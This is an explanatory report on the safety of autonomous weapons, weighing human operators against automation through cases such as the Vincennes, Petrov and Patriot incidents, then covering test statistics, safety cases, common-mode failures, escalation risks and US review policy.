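On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. The data were largely right, and the crew misinterpreted them under extreme stress. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. That perhaps overstates what Aegis did, since people still had to interpret the data and compare successive altitude figures on the displays to tell whether a plane was climbing.

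Automation bias can't explain why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, because the crew would not have fired if they had trusted the ship's data more. Telling crews to trust the machine less would therefore have done nothing to prevent that accident, though it would have stopped a Patriot crew from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003 after their display wrongly marked the jet as a missile.

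The best-known case of a person correcting a machine involves Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. His orders were to report an attack, and Scharre explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast why Petrov didn't. The satellite system was new, and Petrov knew that new technology often fails. A real American first strike would have used far more than five missiles. He also called the operators of ground-based radars, who saw nothing. He later said he had put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

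Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm all came from outside the system that raised it, so his judgement was independent of the system's error. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information. The symbol on their display and the failed IFF request both came from the same equipment, and the radio link that might have told them about a returning friendly plane was weak.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false, but one officer's good judgement is weak evidence about officers in general. He put the odds of a real attack at 50%, and a colleague who thought the same might well have reported one. Petrov could also risk waiting, which a ship's crew under missile attack can't, because the Soviet Union had built its forces to survive a first strike and retaliate, though at a severe disadvantage.

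Scharre said that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, objected that today's language models can take account of context and stakes, and might also find an attack with five missiles implausible. She is probably right about that inference, but a model that received only the satellite data would have had no radar operators to call. Petrov's intelligence and his access to a second source of information both helped protect the world in 1983, and a designer can give a second source to either a person or a program.

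### Are people the weaker safeguard?

Some people conclude from cases like the *Vincennes* that the operator is the part most likely to fail, and they can cite many other incidents. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, also examines the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. People launched the missiles in both cases, killing 474 passengers and crew. The Defense Science Board describes a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in 2003, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the battery seemed hostile. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down a friendly fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

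These cases show that operators make terrible mistakes, but we can't tell from them whether a weapon is safer without an operator, because investigators study the attacks that went wrong. When an operator sees a false alarm and doesn't fire, there may be no record of it. Hawley mentions stories of near misses in the 1991 war, in which Patriot's automatic mode misclassified aircraft but nobody shot them down. No one seems to have counted these near misses.

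An operator who errs more often than the machine can still prevent wrongful attacks, so comparing their error rates is also the wrong way to decide whether to keep the operator. In the tank example, the detector flagged 1% of civilian objects and the person wrongly approved 5%. Adding the person still removed 95% of the wrongful attacks, assuming the two erred independently. This is the main reply to proposals to remove the operator. Machines also make mistakes that no person would make, such as taking the toy turtle for a rifle, which supports this reply.

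The system has to be designed so that the operator can judge a target independently of the classifier. A screen that shows only the classifier's conclusion gives the operator no basis for disagreeing. Showing the raw image helps, and so does showing a reading from a different sensor. Asking for the operator's judgement before revealing the machine's, as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets, probably helps too. These steps take time, so they are practical for a drone following a lorry but not for a ship that has ten seconds to respond.

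The second check also blocks some correct attacks. The person in the example reduced them from 9.5 to 8.6. For a drone, that means a few tanks get away, but for a ship, the same share of extra misses would let through about one missile in ten because somebody wrongly rejected it as a target. The case for a human veto is therefore strongest for attack weapons used among civilians and weakest for the last seconds of a ship's defence.

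If people and machines make different mistakes, the machine can also check the person. Software that required confirmation before a crew fired on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved Flight 655. An enemy could exploit this check by sending a false code, so a warning would be better than an absolute block.

### Judging the whole process

Lewis (2018), of the American research organisation CNA, argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that this focus on the last person before the attack is too narrow. People also set policy, review the law, develop and test equipment, plan operations and assess the results afterwards, and Lewis counts all of this as human control. He thinks many popular fears about autonomous weapons overlook it and that the real risk from them is low. He worries more about practical matters that are neglected while attention goes to lesser risks.

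The Tornado inquiry supports his view that the wider process matters. Several of the eight factors the Ministry of Defence lists arose well before the crew's last minute. Planners had set the return route without allowing for the Patriots' positions, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. The battery lacked a common code and a proper radio link. Fixing one of these might have saved the plane without anyone in the battery having to catch the computer's mistake. An enemy also can't use jamming to undo earlier decisions, such as routing friendly aircraft away from the missiles.

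But involving more people in a process doesn't necessarily add more checks. Analysts, planners and commanders all handled the target list that included the school at Minab, and they all relied on the same outdated record. Each could assume that someone else had verified it. Lewis himself warns that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque, which would leave commanders even less to examine when they approve a plan.

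Control exercised in advance also can't respond to later events. A commander who approves a search area at noon can exclude a hospital from it but can't know that a soldier in the area will surrender at one o'clock. If states accept the noon approval as sufficient human control, almost any autonomous weapon will meet the requirement. A stricter test is to ask, for a specific mistake such as attacking a bus full of refugees, who could have known enough in time to prevent it. If no one could have, the people in the process are not a safeguard against that mistake, however many there are.

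The senior RAF officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry added his own recommendations, including that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and that the Tornado be modified to show a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed. Both measures would give the aircrew a chance to correct the fault before a Patriot crew had to make a decision about them.

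## Testing, and the accidents that testing misses

Limits, monitors and operators are meant to catch the errors that remain after a weapon passes its tests. Nobody can know how many remain without knowing which errors the tests could detect, and tests detect missed engagements much more easily than wrongful attacks.

### What a test has to show

To measure missed engagements, testers put real targets or good copies in front of the weapon and count how many it fails to attack. If it fails to attack 15 of 300 tanks, its miss rate is about 5%, and the true rate probably lies between 3% and 8%. That is precise enough for most planning, since a commander can send a few extra weapons to compensate.

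To measure wrongful attacks, testers have to show the weapon things it should spare. If the range held only tanks, a weapon that attacked everything would get a perfect score, so a count of hits means little unless the testers also report how many harmless objects the weapon examined and left alone. The range needs targets too, because a weapon that never fired would get a perfect score if it were shown only buses.

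Wrongful attacks also have to be much rarer than misses, which makes them harder to observe. At a threshold of 0.99, the tank detector missed 30% of tanks and attacked 0.1% of lorries. Testers would probably see a miss within the first few tanks. But if they showed the detector 100 lorries, it would have a 90% chance of attacking none, and they might conclude that it never attacks lorries.

### The rule of three

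Suppose a weapon examines *n* civilian objects in a test and attacks none. If its true rate of wrongful attacks is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians define the 95% upper bound as the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so they solve:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

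| Trials without a wrongful attack | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The weapon's true rate of wrongful attacks may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. A single wrongful attack during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, the testers need 30,000 new trials, because the old trials tested a different classifier.

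Even a rate of one wrongful attack per 10,000 civilian objects examined may be too high, because a weapon that examines 1,000 of them per mission would make a wrongful attack about once every ten missions. The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 needed a far lower rate. Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board's judgement that 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If the number was two million, the two wrongful attacks amount to a rate of one in a million, and testers would have needed three million trials without a wrongful attack to show that the rate was no higher than that.

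The trials must also be independent. If 30,000 test images show only 300 lorries from 100 angles each, and the classifier's mistakes depend mainly on the lorry, the test is worth little more than 300 trials. The upper bound is then about 1 in 100.

Finally, the trials must resemble the weapon's actual use. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, calls for tests that represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected surroundings "to the greatest extent practicable". For a weapon that will search a town, even the best practicable test may fall far short of what is needed, because an army can't fill a test range with frightened refugees and won't know which decoys the enemy is preparing.

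Testers could get closer by flying the sensor and classifier over real roads without a warhead. A hundred flights that each passed 300 different vehicles would provide 30,000 trials, though all with peacetime traffic. Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on this kind of testing. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that Google's cars had by then covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and that Google still wanted considerably more testing before production. Test drives can expose a car to the conditions it will be used in, but a weapon can't be tested in real combat before it is first used there.

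### What simulation adds

A simulation can run millions of trials, including trials of situations too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage. Suppose one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft approaching an air defence battery has a broken IFF transponder. Testers could wait months to see this happen, but engineers can simulate it 10,000 times in an afternoon. If the simulated battery fires on 200 of those aircraft, or 2%, this situation adds about two wrongful attacks per 100,000 friendly flights. The engineers can do the same for other situations and add up the results.

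The total leaves out every situation that nobody thought to simulate. It also depends on whether the simulated radar behaves like a real one. Engineers can run the same 200 trials on the range and in simulation and compare the results, but agreement in 200 trials can't confirm that the simulation is accurate about an event that happens once in 10,000 trials.

Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If the simulated weapon attacks an ambulance in heavy rain, testers can spray a real ambulance with water and check whether the real weapon makes the same mistake. It is much harder to work out what a million simulated runs without a mistake show about the real weapon.

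American policy is moving towards more simulation. GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to require repeated rounds of testing and the use of digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires AI "sandboxes", which are isolated systems for experiments, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

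### Why old evidence expires

A software update can correct 100 of a classifier's mistakes and introduce 20 new ones. Unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect target recognition, they have to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero.

Replacing models quickly makes this harder. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered in its January 2026 AI strategy that its forces be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. The order covers commercial models across the department and doesn't mention target classifiers. If the army applied the same schedule to a target classifier, testers would need to run 1,000 new trials a day to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 before the next version arrived.

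Engineers should run each new version of the software on stored images, which can be done within hours and will reveal any familiar object the new version has begun to misclassify. But if they repeatedly choose the version that scores best on those images, they will gradually select for success on that set, so they need a second set that nobody uses until the final test.

If engineers update only the classifier, earlier tests of the fuze and of a separate boundary monitor remain valid, which is another reason to keep the monitor separate. On a new battlefield, distribution shift can make the software's measured error rate irrelevant even if the software has not changed. Thirty thousand trials without an error in a desert are little evidence of how the weapon will perform in a town, although they remain good evidence for that desert.

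### Safety cases

No single test can settle whether a weapon is safe enough, so engineers in several industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

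Safety cases for railways and nuclear plants usually assume that engineers built the system to a precise specification and know how its parts can fail. Lee and colleagues explain why AI breaks these assumptions. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, its behaviour may change with its surroundings, and another company may update it without the owner's control. Their proposal covers AI in general, and their worked example is a government system that evaluates tenders.

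For a drone with a learned target classifier, the main claim would have to specify the place, time and type of target. For example, it could be that during a two-hour search of certain roads, the drone will attack fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines and at least 70% of the tanks. The engineers would need to support several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
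|---|---|---|
| The classifier rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks | 30,000 independent trials with no such mistake | Some test images were also in the training data |
| The test conditions match these roads | Recent pictures of the local traffic | Refugees arrive on tractors |
| The drone abstains on unfamiliar objects | Tests with vehicles that engineers left out of training | An unfamiliar vehicle closely resembles a tank |
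| One drone can make at most two attacks without approval | Inspection and tests of the counter | Someone changes the limit before launch |
| The drone attacks most tanks | Trials with damaged and camouflaged tanks | The enemy adopts new camouflage |
| The drone runs the version that passed the tests | A check of the software's digital signature | A unit installs an urgent update and skips the check |

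The right-hand column is the most useful part for a commander because it lists reasons not to launch the drone. It also shows which claims someone must recheck before each mission.

A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, though engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited outsider check each safety case.

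Engineers could make a good case that a weapon is safe enough by showing that it is no worse than a human crew. To do so, they would need to know how often crews attack civilians by mistake in similar conditions, and armed forces rarely have a reliable count.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so a problem in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

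His main example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

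Each fault was ordinary. The danger came from their combination, so a test of any one part would have missed it. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together and 161,700 groups of three, so testers can't try them all.

Scharre thinks modern weapons have the same properties. The Tornado was lost only because the computer's classification, the IFF and the crew's check failed together. In war, an enemy is also searching for such combinations of failures.

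UNIDIR adds that the people who launch an autonomous weapon may have no contact with it, whereas operators at Three Mile Island at least had gauges to look at. A commander might even forbid contact, because radio signals could give away a surprise attack. UNIDIR also warns that safeguards can cause accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others, and because people may take greater risks when they trust it. The standby rule that Patriot crews followed after the Tornado's loss was such a safeguard, and it contributed to the second shooting.

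That doesn't make safeguards useless, but it is a reason to test each new one together with the rest of the system and the people who use it.

Perrow's word "inevitable" also needs care, because repeated use can make an accident nearly certain even in a simple weapon. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful attack each time it is used, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 63% after 10,000 uses and 95% after 30,000, whether the weapon is a landmine or a drone swarm. Complexity makes the 1 in 10,000 impossible to estimate with confidence, because the figure leaves out combinations of events that nobody has seen. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. If a complex system runs for 40 years without a disaster, his supporters can reply that 40 years wasn't long enough.

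### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers have studied organisations that run dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They argue that good management can make very hazardous work extremely safe. These organisations constantly train and look for small failures that could grow into large ones, and they encourage junior staff to speak up.

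In Scott Sagan's comparison of the two schools, reprinted by UNIDIR, high-reliability theorists expect people in organisations to learn from accidents and simulations, while normal-accident theorists expect them to hide their mistakes and rewrite the history of what happened. Normal-accident theorists also expect training to fail, because nobody can train for an event that nobody has imagined.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how the crews of Navy ships with the Aegis combat system write detailed rules for its automatic functions. The rules set out which threats the system may engage and whether it must wait for a person. Crews test the rules and change them as the ship moves to new waters, and the captain decides when to allow automatic firing. The automation therefore carries out decisions that people on the ship have thought about beforehand. By contrast, Army investigators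 criticised the 2003 crews of Patriot, another American air defence system, for "trusting the system without question".

Both systems are highly automated and defend against fast missiles, so the comparison suggests that an organisation's habits matter as much as its machines. But the *Vincennes* was also an Aegis ship, as was the USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down a friendly fighter over the Red Sea in 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), the fighter belonged to the *Gettysburg*'s own naval group and was returning with several others from a strike in Yemen.

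The U.S. Navy blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion within the group and the absence of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a doubtful decision strongly enough. The ship also nearly hit a second friendly aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that key equipment had been failing for weeks. The data link between ships and aircraft often went down, and the group had left faults in its IFF system largely unrepaired. The cruiser and the aircraft carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.

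Supporters of either theory can cite this case. High-reliability theorists can say that the group neglected the habits they recommend, and that better training might have saved the aircraft. Their critics can reply that a navy with decades of Aegis experience still let those habits lapse. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board had complained that no one had properly fixed the IFF's poor performance. Almost 20 years later, another unit went into combat with IFF faults it knew about.

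A carrier crew's good habits are harder to transfer to a weapon that nobody supervises. The crew launches aircraft many times a day and sees at once what went wrong, but an autonomous drone may fly only once, out of contact, and destroy itself. The organisation can still plan carefully and investigate afterwards, but nobody is aboard to notice when something looks odd.

### One flaw in every copy

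Scharre notes that in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, because the waves were higher than the flood walls that protected all the generators. This was a common-mode failure, and copies of a program can fail together in the same way.

Suppose again that a fleet has 50 drones with 20 munitions each. On any mission, each drone has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it use all its munitions on wrongful attacks. If the faults are independent, the fleet averages half a drone failure, or ten wrongful attacks, per mission. Five or more drones fail together in only about one mission in 7,000. If all the drones instead share a software flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing on a mission, the average is still ten wrongful attacks. But 99 missions in 100 go without a fault, and in the other one the fleet could make up to 1,000 wrongful attacks.

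These two fleets are equally safe on average, but if the faults are independent, people would soon see a drone go wrong and could investigate. If the drones share a flaw, people could fly dozens of missions without a problem and become more confident each time. Testing more copies wouldn't help, because 50 drones examining the same lorry under the same conditions test their software only once.

A shared flaw can also make a whole fleet stop. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their instructions and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen idled. Idling is a cautious fallback,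 and the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But the drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and in a battle the whole fleet would have been out of action at once.

Armed forces can reduce this risk by installing an update on five drones before the other 45, or by launching a few and checking what they hit before sending the rest. Both precautions take time. They work only if the flaw appears early, so they wouldn't reveal one that an enemy was waiting to exploit until the main battle.

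### When opposing machines react to each other

Testers can examine their own side's software, but when two armies' autonomous weapons meet, each side's engineers know only half of the combined system.

Suppose drones from two hostile countries patrol a border. One country's drones fly towards any intruder for a closer look, and are allowed to fire back at whatever shoots at them. The other country's drones treat anything that approaches quickly as an attack, and fire at it. Each rule seems reasonable, but a gust of wind that blows one drone across the border could start a battle.

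Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side fires 1.2 shots for every shot it receives, the tenth reply to one mistaken shot is about six shots, and the twentieth is about 38. If each fires 0.8, the exchange soon dies out. With five seconds between replies, 20 replies take less than two minutes, which may be too little time for officers on either side to find out what is happening.

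No one has documented autonomous weapons escalating a conflict in this way, so writers often use the stock market as an analogy. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The official investigation found that an automated program had made a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had then reacted to the sale and to one another. Scharre notes that this account is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and outside researchers point to several causes acting together. In all these accounts, automated trading made the fall worse.

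The crash shows that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, faster than people can respond. It also shows how people can manipulate predictable programs. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war, could similarly provoke a drone whose reactions it had studied.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that nobody has the equivalent power to pause a war. Exchanges also cancelled many of the strangest trades of 2010 afterwards, whereas deaths are irreversible. But trading programs react in thousandths of a second and can trade as long as they have money, while drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. A firefight between drones would therefore usually be slower than a market crash, and might end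 by itself.

Each army can build its own circuit breaker. For example, it could let its drones fire one defensive shot and then require a person's approval to fire again, though this would put the drones at a disadvantage if the attack were real. A precaution with a smaller disadvantage is to let weapons automatically destroy incoming missiles but not the ship or base that launched them. This protects the defenders for a while, and the other side has less reason to respond because it loses only missiles.

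### Recent test failures

American tests of autonomous vehicles in 2025 and 2026 revealed many ordinary faults. In July 2025, during a naval test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters reported that both incidents involved human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. That breakdown fits the pattern Perrow described, in which accidents arise from interactions between systems.

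In April 2026 a prototype drone fighter, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Flights resumed on 21 May after a safety review and software changes.

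Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich said that the response to the crash supported accepting risk in tests "instead of operational risk", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. His view is reasonable, because the crash injured nobody and exposed a fault that might otherwise have appeared in combat. After two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, a company spokesperson similarly told Reuters that test failures are a natural and intentional part of development, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

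This reasoning works for faults that are easy to see, such as those that cause a crash and leave wreckage to examine. None of these incidents involved a weapon that chose the wrong target, and a few dozen prototype flights would be very unlikely to reveal a mistake that affects one object in 10,000.

Buyers also have to learn about failures. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) found that Shield AI's V-BAT drones had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. A whistleblower complaint alleges the company obscured technical flaws to win military sales. Shield AI says it has a strong safety record and that mishaps are common for this kind of drone. The V-BAT isn't an autonomous weapon, but the allegation illustrates why governments want someone other than the seller to judge tests.

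### Changes to American weapons testing

Operational tests examine whether a weapon works in realistic conditions with ordinary troops. In the United States, the armed services run most of them, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks that the tests are adequate. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that a weapon's builders and managers may not admit that they tested it badly.

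In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps.

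Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know well. One gap is in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, a common reason for an autonomous weapon to need its fallback. GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not identify one that had. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That may be a sensible trade when soldiers urgently need a weapon, but with fewer independent testers, some of the acquisition risk will become operational risk that nobody has measured.

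The Department of War's AI strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast adoption. The department created a board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive the directive's testing rules, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026). Officials said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the unclassified details, according to Lebanon24, an Arabic news site summarising an article in Responsible Statecraft. This is a serious concern for autonomous weapons, because an enemy who learned which objects fool a classifier would use them. But secrecy also hides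 faults from outside experts who might find a solution. Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, Democratic members of Congress, demanded that Hegseth justify both the staff cuts and the withdrawal of the reports, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

Monitoring after deployment could make up for some of the missing tests, but it isn't guaranteed either. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which help to identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent the others.

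The Pentagon's newest programme for autonomous systems, Project Agincourt, relies even more on experience in the field. Its leaders wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity, MeriTalk reports. Combat is a realistic test, and units will quickly notice a drone that fails to hit tanks. They are much less likely to notice one that hits civilian lorries, because somebody has to visit the site or study the pictures afterwards. If nobody does, the military could end up choosing the drone that attacks most readily.

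## How much risk of failure is acceptable, and who decides

Tests can show that a weapon probably makes no more than one wrongful attack per 10,000 civilian objects, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Governments, lawyers and campaigners judge this by four main standards, which differ on how strict to be and who should decide.

### Four standards

Ronald Arkin and others would accept an autonomous weapon that is no worse than trained soldiers. They argue that it makes no difference to a family in a car whether a person or a program mistakes them for a threat. If a machine makes that mistake less often, an army that refuses to use it accepts more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. Nobody bans soldiers because some panic, so it seems inconsistent to demand perfection from a machine.

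The United States relies on senior officials to approve autonomous weapons after realistic testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. The argument for this approach is that no single error rate suits every weapon. A rate that is acceptable in mid-ocean may be unacceptable in a city, and only people who have seen the test results, the legal advice and the plan for using the weapon can weigh them together. If they judge badly, their superiors and ultimately voters can hold them responsible.

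The ICRC's position paper, first published in October 2025, calls for a treaty banning weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Knowing a weapon's average error rate isn't enough, because the law applies to each attack and a commander can't judge the lawfulness of a strike that nobody could foresee. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" and says that weapons that use machine learning, along with some swarms, are likely to fall short.

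The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. States disagree about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none. Many supporters also have a moral objection that no error rate, however low, would resolve. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line", according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

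### The ship and the drone

Suppose a warship in mid-ocean has a missile defence that fires automatically at fast incoming objects while the crew watches. Suppose also that an army wants to send a drone with no radio link to search the roads near a town for enemy troop carriers. The four standards lead to similar conclusions about the ship but not about the drone:

| Standard | Ship's missile defence | Drone near a town | Who decides |
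|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than trained soldiers | Passes, because people are too slow to stop most missiles | Unknown without a count of soldiers' own mistakes | Whoever compares the error rates |
| Senior approval after realistic testing | Needs testing but not senior review | Could pass or fail | Pentagon officials |
| Effects the user can foresee | Passes if no aircraft or boats are nearby | Fails if civilian vehicles are likely to trigger an attack | Military lawyers and the commander |
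| No attacks on people | Passes | Passes, because it targets vehicles | States, through a treaty |

Even if the drone made fewer mistakes per attack than soldiers, it could harm more civilians by letting the army attack more often. Suppose piloted drones hit a civilian vehicle in 2 of every 100 attacks and autonomous ones in 1 of every 100. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a strike with one small piloted drone now takes three to six people, and recommends software to reduce that burden. If needing fewer people lets the army make five times as many attacks, it would hit 5 civilian vehicles where it used to hit 2. The extra attacks may achieve enough to justify this, but people in the town would be in more danger.

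In a case much like the drone's, the ICRC considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. It adds that the duty of precautions may require the army to choose another weapon that would let a person call off the strike, if using it is feasible. A piloted drone might be such an alternative near the town, but the ship has none because no person could aim at a missile quickly enough.

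Foreseeability is an imprecise standard. A user can't be certain that a drone with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 will never attack a lorry, so someone must either set a number for "reasonable" certainty or judge what counts as reasonable. The ICRC's suspicion of machine learning is too broad if it covers a classifier that detects submarines in deep water.

The ban on attacking people allows the drone, even though it sounds like the strictest standard. It would protect a soldier on foot but not one inside a troop carrier. The ICRC makes this distinction because a troop carrier remains military equipment, while a person may surrender at any moment. It also combines the ban with other limits, including one that would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Without those limits, the ban would protect infantry better than refugees in a lorry that resembles a troop carrier. The ban would also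 cause some missed engagements, since an outnumbered garrison would need a person to control every gun it used against attacking infantry.

### How the Pentagon reviews a new weapon

The Department of Defense's directive sets out the American review procedure:

1. The organisation that wants the weapon establishes whether it needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, and neither do supervised defences like the ship's.
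2. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and a preliminary legal review.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three decide again. They check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have completed their review.
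4. If engineers substantially change the software, or commanders want to use the weapon against new targets or in new surroundings, it needs both approvals again unless the earlier ones cover the change.

The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

This procedure doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) takes this to mean that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is misleading because it cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule.

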